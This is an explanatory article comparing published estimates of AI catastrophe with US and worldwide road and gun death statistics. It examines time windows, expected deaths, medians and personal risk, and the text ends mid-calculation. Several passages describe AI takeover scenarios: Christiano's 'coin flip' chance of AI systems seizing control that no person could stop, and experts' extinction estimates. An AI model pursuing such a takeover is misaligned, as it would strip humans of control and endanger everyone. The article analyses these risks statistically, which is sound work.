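# Comparing estimates of AI catastrophe with gun deaths and road deaths

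## The figures being compared

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A colleague, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026).

Few people have an intuitive sense of a number like Hubinger's, so those who discuss it often compare it with a familiar death toll, called the comparison figure, such as a year of road deaths or gun deaths in the United States. The comparison figure helps with both very small probabilities and very large death tolls, because people can't picture a one-in-a-million chance or eight billion deaths.

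Sometimes a comparison is only meant to make the number easier to grasp. Tom's Hardware remarked that Hubinger's estimate was slightly lower than the New York Jets' odds of making the 2026 playoffs. Other comparisons are used to argue that AI risk should take priority. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Coxon's claim that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". People also use comparisons to play down the risk. In the same article, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls an AI doomsday "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Road deaths can serve any of these purposes. An advocate can point out that a one-in-ten chance of extinction far outweighs them, and a sceptic can answer that cars kill tens of thousands of Americans every year while nobody has yet died in an AI catastrophe.

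### Road deaths and gun deaths

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 39,254 road deaths in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a statistical projection of 36,640 for 2025, the latest full-year figure, which the agency expects to revise slightly. Road deaths have been falling since the spring of 2022, so older figures overstate the current level. The 2021 figure of 43,230 is 18% higher than the 2025 projection.

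In 2024, the latest year with complete data, 44,447 people in the United States died from gun injuries. *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* (Gramlich, 2026) breaks down this count, which comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), into 27,593 suicides, 15,364 homicides and 1,490 other deaths. The other deaths were from shootings that involved law enforcement (636), accidents (450) and undetermined circumstances (404). CDC's *Fast Facts* page gives the total as about 121 deaths a day.

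Worldwide, 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). An older figure of 1.19 million is still used, including in the WHO fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (May 2026).

Dividing these tolls by the population gives a yearly rate per person. The table uses round figures of 340 million for the United States and 8.2 billion for the world.

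| Cause of death | Year | Deaths | Per 100,000 people | Average person's chance that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US roads (early estimate) | 2025 | 36,640 | 10.8 | 1 in 9,300 |
| US roads | 2024 | 39,254 | 11.5 | 1 in 8,700 |
| US guns, all | 2024 | 44,447 | 13.1 | 1 in 7,600 |
| US guns, suicide | 2024 | 27,593 | 8.1 | 1 in 12,300 |
| US guns, homicide | 2024 | 15,364 | 4.5 | 1 in 22,100 |
| US guns, other | 2024 | 1,490 | 0.4 | 1 in 228,000 |
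| World roads | 2025 | 1.16 million | 14.1 | 1 in 7,100 |

Official rates differ a little from these. The CDC's rate for all gun deaths is 12.8 per 100,000 because the agency adjusts for age, so that places and years with different age mixes can be compared. NHTSA publishes its rate by distance, 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. This rate is useful for tracking whether driving is getting safer, but not for comparisons with AI, because exposure to AI isn't measured in miles. WHO's *New data will help to halve road safety deaths* (2024) gives a worldwide road death rate of 15 per 100,000 in 2021.

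An average can also differ greatly from a person's actual risk. KFF's *Deaths Due to Firearms and Death Rates per 100,000 Population by Sex* shows a 2024 gun death rate of 22.1 per 100,000 for men and 3.7 for women, and Gramlich's state figures range from 3.7 in Hawaii to 28.0 in Mississippi.

An AI estimate can look large or small beside "gun deaths" depending on which deaths are counted. Homicides, in which one person shoots another, are about a third of the total. Mass shootings account for far fewer deaths, and the count depends heavily on the definition. Gramlich gives 23 deaths in 2024 under the FBI's definition of an active shooter incident and 510 under the definition used by the Gun Violence Archive, an online database that includes any incident in which four or more people are shot.

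### Three kinds of AI figure

AI insiders usually give their estimates as a p(doom), informal shorthand for one person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or something close to it. Scribner lists several, including 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, around 20% from Elon Musk, and between 10% and 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. These people may not be estimating the same thing. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The listed estimates also have no time window, so Musk's 20% could refer to the next ten years or the next hundred.

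Hubinger's figure is better specified than most because it includes both an outcome (everyone dies) and a period (a decade). The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changes "more than 10%" to 10%. It also omits two qualifications given in the article's summary, that the danger holds "without proper safeguards" and that Hubinger regards current risks as low. Hinton says of all such estimates that people are "just giving you their gut feeling", and whether a p(doom) means anything is a separate dispute.

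A survey or panel averages many people's guesses instead of relying on one person's. A recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks, from privacy loss and fraud to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period 2025 to 2030.

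The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both averages fell to 12% when the panel assumed that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, but no risk dropped below 5%.

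The study counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. An event that kills no one can qualify on financial damage alone, so the 21.5% is not the chance of a million deaths, and multiplying the two does not give an expected death toll of 215,000. Some experts may have been thinking mainly of deaths and others mainly of money, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have relied on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions" and mentions the financial threshold only further down.

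The study's threshold for "catastrophe" is on the order of the harm traffic already causes worldwide, and far below extinction. Road crashes kill 1.16 million people a year, which exceeds the study's threshold for deaths. WHO's fact sheet says crashes cost most countries 3% of their gross domestic product, and at that rate any economy larger than about $3.3 trillion loses enough each year to meet the financial threshold of $100 billion. The researchers had set that threshold at $10 billion in pilot testing, but raised it because some AI risks already do more damage than that every year. American road and gun deaths together, at recent levels, total roughly 400,000 over five years, which is below the threshold for deaths. Estimates are lower for more extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of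 between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

The 18 estimates also can't be added together to give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same few events caused all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%, the largest estimate for any single risk. The panel never estimated the combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated.

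The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteers, and had no established record of accurate forecasting. Each rated only the risks they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than the field as a whole, and that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The averages are decent evidence that a broad group of specialists takes these dangers seriously, but much weaker evidence that the true chance is 21% rather than, say, 5%.

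To produce a modelled annual toll, an analyst estimates how often some disaster might happen in a year, how much AI changes that, and how many people would die, then multiplies these estimates to get deaths per year. The researcher Luca Righetti has produced a toll of this kind. Because it uses the same unit as the road statistics, a modelled toll is the most natural of the AI figures to compare with them. But the shared unit can hide the fact that NHTSA's number is based on crash records, whereas each part of a model may be somebody's judgement.

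### The quantities involved

A *probability* is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), so 10% is 0.1, or one chance in ten. Some probabilities are observed frequencies, which come from counting. For example, 36,640 road deaths divided by 340 million people is about 0.00011. Hubinger's 10% is a judged probability, because there are no past cases of AI killing everyone to count.

*Expected deaths* are the number of deaths in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added together. If there is a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 99% chance that nobody dies, the expected deaths are 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. Ten is an average over many such situations, in each of which either 1,000 people die or none do.

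The *time window* is the period a probability covers, and mismatched windows are one of the most common sources of error in comparisons. Road statistics cover one year, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over a decade would be about 1.05% a year. This is slightly more than a tenth of 10% because each year's risk applies only if the earlier years passed safely. In the other direction, a 1 in 9,300 chance of dying on the road in a year becomes roughly 1 in 115 if it holds steady over 80 years. The choice of window can therefore make the same hazard sound remote or ordinary.

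Small personal risks are easier to express in *micromorts*. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The average American's risk of dying on the road in 2025 was about 108 micromorts, or about two a week.

*Added risk* is the risk with AI minus the risk there would be without it. Suppose the chance of a deliberately caused pandemic over the next decade were 2% without AI and 3% with it (both numbers are invented). The added risk would be one percentage point, and blaming AI for the whole 3% would overstate its contribution threefold. The distinction matters a lot for cyberattacks and weapons, which existed before AI, but hardly matters for extinction by runaway AI, since that risk is zero without AI. Saeri and colleagues asked about the likelihood of catastrophic harm from attacks that use AI, but not how many of those attacks would have happened anyway, so the panel's 21.0% may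 be higher than the risk AI adds.

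## Turning a rare catastrophe into deaths per year

The most detailed modelled estimate of deaths from AI comes from GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how many people would die each year in epidemics that "lone wolves" start on purpose, and how much that number would rise with more capable AI. A lone wolf here is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation.

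The estimate with AI assumes that future AI passes two tests and that nobody adds safeguards. The first is a trial in which AI must raise the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The second is an exercise in which expert judges must rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Under these conditions, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase of 12,000.

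### The six factors

The model multiplies six numbers:

1. how many people have the relevant education and enough money
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles and the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths within three years
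6. the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth turns that chance into deaths.

The evidence for these factors is uneven. There are good data on how many people hold science degrees and how many people natural pandemics have killed, but almost none on how many people would want to start an epidemic. For that last factor, Righetti relied partly on analogies, such as assuming that attempts would be about as common as publicly listed attempts by Americans to assassinate the US president. The resulting estimates for biologists with doctorates range from 0.03 to 3 per million people per year.

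Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through to the total. A computer picked a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this 100,000 times. The brackets in the table show the middle 90% of the results, except in the third row, where they show the range Righetti assumed.

| | Without the AI advance | With it |
|---|---|---|
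| People able to make a virus and avoid being stopped | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Deaths if there is an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers have no doctorate in laboratory biology and Righetti assumes that such people are much less likely to try. Righetti also doubles the rate at which they try, assuming that easier work would tempt more of them. If the central values are multiplied by hand, that doubling accounts for nearly half of the added chance. One reviewer refused to raise the rate, calling the idea "too speculative".

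The factors also multiply each other's effects. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, the yearly death toll stayed below 10,000. It stayed below 33,000 when Righetti raised only their willingness to try, to one in a million, but rose above 100,000 when Righetti raised both.

Eleven reviewers, six subject specialists and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), made their own estimates. Their medians were 2,000 deaths a year without the AI advance and 8,000 with it, an increase of 6,000, which is half of Righetti's. The specialists alone estimated an increase of only 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000. Some reviewers' ranges for the same factor didn't overlap. All eleven had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so any agreement with Righetti is weak confirmation.

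### Medians and averages

Multiplying the table's central probabilities by its death toll doesn't give its figures for expected deaths. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 expected deaths, not the 2,000 in the table, and a 1.05% chance is 26,250, not 14,000. The figures differ because the 2.5 million is an average, while the 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, the middle results when the simulation's runs are sorted from lowest to highest.

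The average death toll can be far higher than the most likely one when a few outcomes are much worse than the rest. Righetti gave reviewers an invented example, an event with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 1 million and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. (The middle figure appears in print as 100,000, but the stated total of 1.4 million requires 1 million.) The average is 5,000 + 400,000 + 1,000,000, or about 1.4 million, while the most likely toll is 10,000. The worst case accounts for 71% of the average.

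Righetti's assumed epidemic size has the same lopsided distribution. It is log-normal, which means it forms a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by ten. For a range from 100,000 to 10 million, the median is 1 million, ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top. The average is about 2.5 million because the largest epidemics raise it. Multiplying the median by the yearly chances gives 1,500 and 10,500 deaths per year, much closer to the published 2,000 and 14,000 than using the average would give.

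This matters because expected deaths are an average, and Righetti's headline "expected deaths" are medians. The headline tables don't give the averages, but the 90% ranges allow a rough estimate. If the yearly tolls are also log-normal, their averages are about 8,000 and 58,000, and the added risk is about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. That moves the added risk from well below both US road deaths and US gun deaths to above both.

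The average is the right number for expected deaths in the strict sense, but it is less reliable than the median because it depends heavily on the most extreme runs, where several uncertain factors were all high at once. The median, however, leaves out much of the danger that makes people worry about epidemics.

### Comparing 12,000 with road and gun deaths

| Comparison figure | Deaths | Added risk of 12,000, as a share | Full range with AI (1,200 to 305,000), as a share |
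|---|---|---|---|
| US roads, 2025 | 36,640 | 33% | 3% to 830% |
| US guns, 2024 | 44,447 | 27% | 3% to 690% |
| World roads, 2025 | 1.16 million | 1% | 0.1% to 26% |

People can make the same estimate sound serious by saying that AI could cause a third as many deaths each year as American roads, or trivial by saying that it would add 1% to the deaths on the world's roads.

Only the second comparison uses the same population for both figures, because Righetti's 12,000 deaths would occur all over the world. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if the deaths fell evenly, about 500 of them would be American. That is 1.4% of US road deaths, close to the worldwide result. A real epidemic wouldn't spread evenly, and an attacker might target a particular country, but the "third of US road deaths" comparison would be accurate only if all 12,000 deaths were American. The opposite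 mistake, comparing the 500 American deaths with road deaths worldwide, would make the risk look about 25 times smaller than it should.

The whole toll with AI ranges from 3% of US road deaths to more than eight times as many, which further weakens any single comparison.

A second mismatch is that the 12,000 is an added risk, whereas the 36,640 is every death on American roads. It is better to compare an increase with a change, such as the drop of about 2,600 in US road deaths between 2024 and 2025, which NHTSA puts at 6.7%. The American share of the added risk, about 500 deaths, is roughly a fifth of that drop. Alternatively, the whole toll with AI, 14,000, is 1.2% of the world road toll.

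This correction is small for Righetti's numbers, where added risk accounts for 12,000 of the 14,000 deaths a year, but large for the six specialists' numbers, where the AI advance accounts for only 2,000 of the 7,000. The correction is easy to miss. Righetti's own conclusion equates an increase of about one percentage point in epidemic risk with 14,000 deaths a year, while the abstract correctly gives 12,000.

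The two figures also differ in scope, since the road toll includes every kind of fatal crash, while Righetti's model covers one kind of attacker and one kind of attack. The model leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk. The figure of 12,000 therefore doesn't cover all the deaths AI might cause, and it depends on AI passing both tests with no new safeguards.

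In discussing policy, Righetti describes the present risk as "much below other public health priorities" and says that even tens of thousands of deaths a year would have to compete with needs such as preventing natural pandemics. Righetti doesn't rank the risk against road or gun deaths specifically. The discussion mentions cars to suggest that AI safeguards could be targeted, as when society required seatbelts instead of banning cars.

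Natural pandemics are a closer match than traffic, because both figures are then modelled estimates of rare, worldwide events. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated future outbreaks and estimated that respiratory pandemics, mainly from influenza and new coronaviruses, will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Righetti's 2.5 million is deaths per epidemic, so the match is a coincidence. The added 12,000 is about 0.5% of the yearly pandemic toll, and the reconstructed average of 50,000 is about 2%. These percentages depend on which pandemic model is used. Righetti gave reviewers a benchmark of a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a COVID-sized pandemic that kills 30 million, or 300,000 expected deaths a year, and 12,000 is 4% of that.

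Righetti also converts the deaths into money. At a US government value of about $8.75 million for each death prevented, 12,000 deaths a year come to roughly $100 billion. That applies a US value to deaths that are mostly non-American. With a worldwide value of $3 million, which Righetti also lists, the total is $36 billion a year.

### How the assumed size changes the toll

The AI advance adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. The table multiplies that increase by different assumed death tolls.

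| Assumed deaths per epidemic | Where the number comes from | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Righetti's minimum for an epidemic | 90 |
| 300,000 | Average epidemic, in an appendix to Righetti's report | 2,700 |
| 1 million | Median of Righetti's range | 9,000 |
| 2.5 million | Average of Righetti's range | 22,500 |
| 10 million | Top of Righetti's range | 90,000 |
| 20 million | COVID-19, by one of Righetti's figures | 180,000 |

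The chance of an epidemic is the same in every row, but the expected deaths per year vary by a factor of 2,000. They exceed annual US road deaths if the epidemic is assumed to kill a little over 4 million people or more.

Historical data still leave a wide range of estimates. Righetti compared several estimates of how deadly epidemics are and found that most implied an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Much of that average came from a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Leaving those out cut the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A modeller therefore has to decide how much weight to give epidemics that large, which have very few historical precedents, and that decision alone can more than halve the estimated toll.

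Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

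These answers cover epidemics above a minimum size but don't include an average size. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. That increase of 1,200 is a floor, because every epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million, the increase would be 30,000, so an advocate and a sceptic could cite the same survey for tolls that differ by a factor of 25.

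The survey's percentages look close to Righetti's, but they describe a different event, which includes laboratory accidents and attackers of any size and excludes epidemics that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people. The two projects also aren't independent, because Righetti co-authored the survey and used its answers as evidence for several factors in the model.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' higher forecast of 1.5% should have applied from then on.

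Later forecasts didn't support that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Of those with AI access, 5.2% finished the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference wasn't statistically significant. A new panel of 77 forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% before hearing the result. The 65 who answered again afterwards put it at 0.2%.

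The new panel gave its 0.3% estimate after o3 had matched the virologists. Its question was also broader, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different members, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people who say a risk would rise fivefold if AI reached some milestone may not raise their estimates that much once AI reaches it. Righetti's figure of 14,000 depends on the same kind of judgement.

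The trial tested models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the results don't show that the risk is gone. The forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. If the average outbreak killed a million people, the difference between 0.2% and 0.7% would be 5,000 expected deaths a year.

### Extinction and very small probabilities

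Extinction would kill everyone in the world, so even a tiny change in its probability greatly changes the number of expected deaths. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used this reasoning when explaining why he had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a new organisation that hopes to give AI safety better theoretical foundations. Gowers (2026) wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians can cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

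The calculation is 0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million lives. This is correct only if "0.1%" means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10% chance would fall to 9.99%, saving an expected 820,000 lives.

Gowers doesn't give a time window for the 8.2 million deaths, so they can't be compared directly with a yearly toll. Spread over ten years, they would be 820,000 deaths a year, about 22 times US road deaths and 70% of road deaths worldwide. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction over a decade comes to 820 million expected deaths, or 82 million a year, about 70 times the worldwide road toll.

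The multiplication is sound. If a small research institute could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, very few other projects would do as much good. But Gowers only supposes that reduction and doesn't present it as an estimate. A road-safety engineer can count crashes before and after building a roundabout, but nobody could check whether the institute had achieved the reduction, because a world with a 9.9% chance of extinction looks just like one with a 10% chance.

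The huge population also makes weak claims look impressive. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction would still save 8,200 expected lives, more than a fifth of the annual US road toll. An estimate that a project reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points is 1,000 times larger than an estimate of one in a million, and the number of people alive is not evidence for either.

### What expected deaths are good for

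Despite these problems, governments need some way to compare rare disasters with everyday causes of death. Madhav and colleagues begin by asking how much priority epidemics should get relative to other needs. A health ministry that looked only at last year's deaths would ignore pandemics in most years and focus almost entirely on them in a few. Averaging deaths over many possible years avoids this, and can also show which rare disasters matter most. Madhav and colleagues estimate 26,000 deaths a year from viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, about a hundredth of their estimate for respiratory pandemics.

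Expected deaths are averages, so they can also be added together, unlike probabilities such as the expert panel's 18 estimates. This works even when disasters are linked, as long as no death is counted twice. Medians can't be added this way, so adding Righetti's 14,000 to other models' medians could give a misleading total.

Expected deaths per year are also useful for judging safeguards. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. At a million deaths per epidemic, those measures would prevent 8,500 expected deaths a year, which a government could weigh against their cost.

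Building the estimate also makes people specify what they disagree about, which a bare claim that AI bioterrorism is "worse than car crashes" does not. A sceptic who thinks Righetti overstates how many people would try to start an epidemic can change that factor in the online version of the model and see how far the total falls.

### What the unit hides

The expected toll of 14,000 deaths a year is an average, and in Righetti's model about 99% of years would have no such epidemic. At a steady 1.05% a year, there would be one roughly every 95 years, and nine decades out of ten would have none, so a run of years without deaths would be weak evidence against the estimate. US road deaths, by contrast, were in the tens of thousands every year from 2021 to 2025. Whether a toll that arrives all at once is as bad as an equal expected toll spread over many years is a separate moral question.

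The unit also counts only deaths. Righetti's headline toll excludes illness, lost schooling and economic damage, all of which an epidemic would cause on a large scale. Road crashes also injure people and damage property, but the ratio of deaths to other harm need not be the same as for an epidemic.

A smaller, likelier event and a larger, less likely one can have the same expected deaths per year. A 1% yearly chance of a million deaths and a 0.01% chance of 100 million both come to 10,000, but a government would prepare for them very differently. It might stock vaccines and hospital supplies for the first, while the second could overwhelm any stockpile, making prevention much more important. The UK's National Risk Register plots likelihood and impact on separate axes, and Righetti places the epidemic estimates on a similar chart. Anyone comparing such a risk with road deaths can give the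 yearly chance and the assumed number of deaths alongside their product.

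## A person's own chance of dying

Expected deaths describe a whole population, but risks can also be compared by how likely each is to kill a particular person. Paul Christiano made such a comparison in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano co-created a widely used method of training AI models on human feedback, and had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September. For most people in the room, Christiano said, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

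### What Christiano's claim requires

The "most likely" cause of death is the one with the highest probability, even if that probability is below 50%. Suppose heart disease would otherwise cause a quarter of the audience's deaths. If AI has a 20% chance of killing each person, heart disease accounts for a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%. Christiano's claim is therefore true if AI's chance of killing a typical listener is above about 20%.

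*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes more of the lecture, in which Christiano called an AI takeover in the next three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and no person could stop them. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die", but also allows for a takeover that people survive. If the chance of takeover is 50%, a listener's chance of dying from one reaches 20% only if a takeover would have at least a 40% chance of killing that listener. Any risk after the three years makes the 20% easier to reach, and slower development makes it harder.

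Some press coverage made the claim stronger. Wells's own subtitle is "AI will probably kill most of us", but a cause with a 20% chance can be the most likely one without being probable. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, applies the coin flip to "the next year or so" instead of three years. Wilkins also quotes an estimate from Christiano, "maybe 20 percent", for the chance that AI stops people from living normally within a year. That estimate covers people who are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage, so it isn't a chance of dying either.

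### A calculation for a 23-year-old man

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer in the effective altruism movement, a 23-year-old man in the UK, estimated his own chance of dying in the next 30 years. He wanted to show that AI was a danger to people alive today, whatever one thinks about future generations. He put his chance of dying from AI at 3.7% and from anything else at 5.3%, so AI made up 41% of the total (3.7 ÷ 9.0).

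The 5.3% came from UK life tables, which give the chance of death at each age. The writer called this "natural causes", but the tables include every cause of death, including car crashes. The 3.7% came from two forecasts. Ajeya Cotra had estimated in 2020 when very powerful AI would arrive, and Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report implied a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived. The writer was therefore assuming about a 47% chance (3.7 divided by 7.9) that such AI would arrive by 2052.

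The next table changes one choice at a time.

| Version | Chance of death from AI | Chance of death from everything else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 30 years | 3.7% | 5.3% | 41% |
| Only half of AI catastrophes kill him | 1.9% | 5.3% | 26% |
| Only a quarter of them kill him | 0.9% | 5.3% | 15% |
| The writer's own, more pessimistic guesses | at least 12.5% | 5.3% | at least 70% |
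| His whole life instead of 30 years | at most 7.9% | at least 92.1% | at most 8% |

The 30-year window matters most. Few 23-year-olds die before 53, so even a modest AI risk makes up a large share of the total. Over a whole lifetime, the other causes make up a larger share, while the AI risk is at most 7.9% even if powerful AI is certain to arrive. The writer acknowledged that using a 30-year window inflated the result.

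The 41% applies only if he dies young, and his chance of living to 53 was about 91%.

Comparing AI with all other causes combined, by contrast, makes AI look less important. The writer estimated that no single cause accounted for more than a quarter of other deaths, which puts the largest at about 1.3%. At 3.7%, AI was nearly three times as likely to kill him as any other single cause. It would still be the most likely cause if only half of AI catastrophes killed him, but not if only a quarter did.

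Carlsmith's 7.9% needs this adjustment because his report is mainly about humanity losing control to AI, which some or even most people might survive. The writer assumed that a person would die in any such catastrophe.

After a reader objected, he also conceded that he had been wrong to ignore pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes. AI may be the largest threat to humanity's survival without being the largest threat to an individual's. For example, a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills a fifth of the population gives each person, on average, a 1% chance of dying, the same as a 1% chance of human extinction.

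Other readers disputed whether the AI figure needed an error range, but a simpler problem now is its age. Both forecasts predate ChatGPT, and Christiano's warning concerns the next three years, not the next 30. Hubinger's estimate is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Death rates rise with age, so a 23-year-old's chance of dying from other causes in the first ten years is less than a third of the 30-year figure of 5.3%, or under 1.8%. AI would then make up at least 85% of the total risk. The original 41% is still useful as a worked example, but it is too old to quote as a current estimate.

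### Catastrophes and car crashes

Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and former economics professor, made a similar comparison with road deaths in *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (Leigh, 2021). According to the publisher's description of the 2024 paperback, a typical American has a 1 in 6 chance of dying in a catastrophe such as nuclear war, bioterrorism or out-of-control AI, which is fifteen times the risk of dying in a car crash and thirty-one times the risk of being murdered.

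The 1 in 6 figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Leigh confirms this in *What's the worst that could happen?*, an article for the Lowy Institute, and describes the estimate as the chance of a "species-ending event" in the next century.

The "fifteen times" figure can be reproduced by comparing both risks as yearly averages. A 1 in 6 chance over a century averages 1 in 600 a year. Road crashes killed 36,355 people in the United States in 2019, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), out of a population of about 328 million, or about 1 in 9,000. Dividing 9,000 by 600 gives 15.

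A description of the book written for Australian readers also uses the figure of fifteen times. Australia's road death rate is less than half the American rate, so the same calculation for a typical Australian should give a figure above thirty.

One problem with calling the 1 in 6 a typical American's chance of dying is that it covers a hundred years, and most Americans alive today won't live that long. If the risk is the same every year, someone with 40 years left faces a 7% chance of catastrophe in that time, less than half of 1 in 6. The ratio of this risk to the risk of dying in a car crash hardly changes, because 40 years of driving is also less dangerous than 100.

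The other problem is that Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), he includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives "in a terrible form, with little or no value". Most people might live through the beginning of a dystopia and die decades later of unrelated causes. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that people who study these risks are at least as concerned about similarly bad outcomes without extinction.

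People often mistake Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe for an estimate of extinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) reports the estimate correctly in its text, but its headline refers to extinction. In a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*, Leigh defined extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act" and then gave Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of it.

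If half of existential catastrophes would kill a given American, that person's risk from catastrophe falls from fifteen times their risk from driving to seven and a half times. Catastrophe would still be the bigger danger unless fewer than one in fifteen were fatal to that person. Ord's estimate therefore supports the claim that catastrophe is more dangerous than driving much better than it supports the exact multiple. It also leaves out disasters that kill many people without permanently damaging humanity's prospects, and including them would raise a person's risk.

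### Converting 10% in ten years

Hubinger's estimate is easier to convert into a person's own chance of dying than Ord's or Christiano's because it is about everyone dying. If an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. For a smaller disaster, the average person's chance is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the share of people it kills.

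To turn a 10% chance over ten years into a yearly risk, assuming that the risk is the same each year:

1. The chance of surviving all ten years is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.
2. The chance of surviving one year is the tenth root of that, 0.90^(1/10) = 0.9895.
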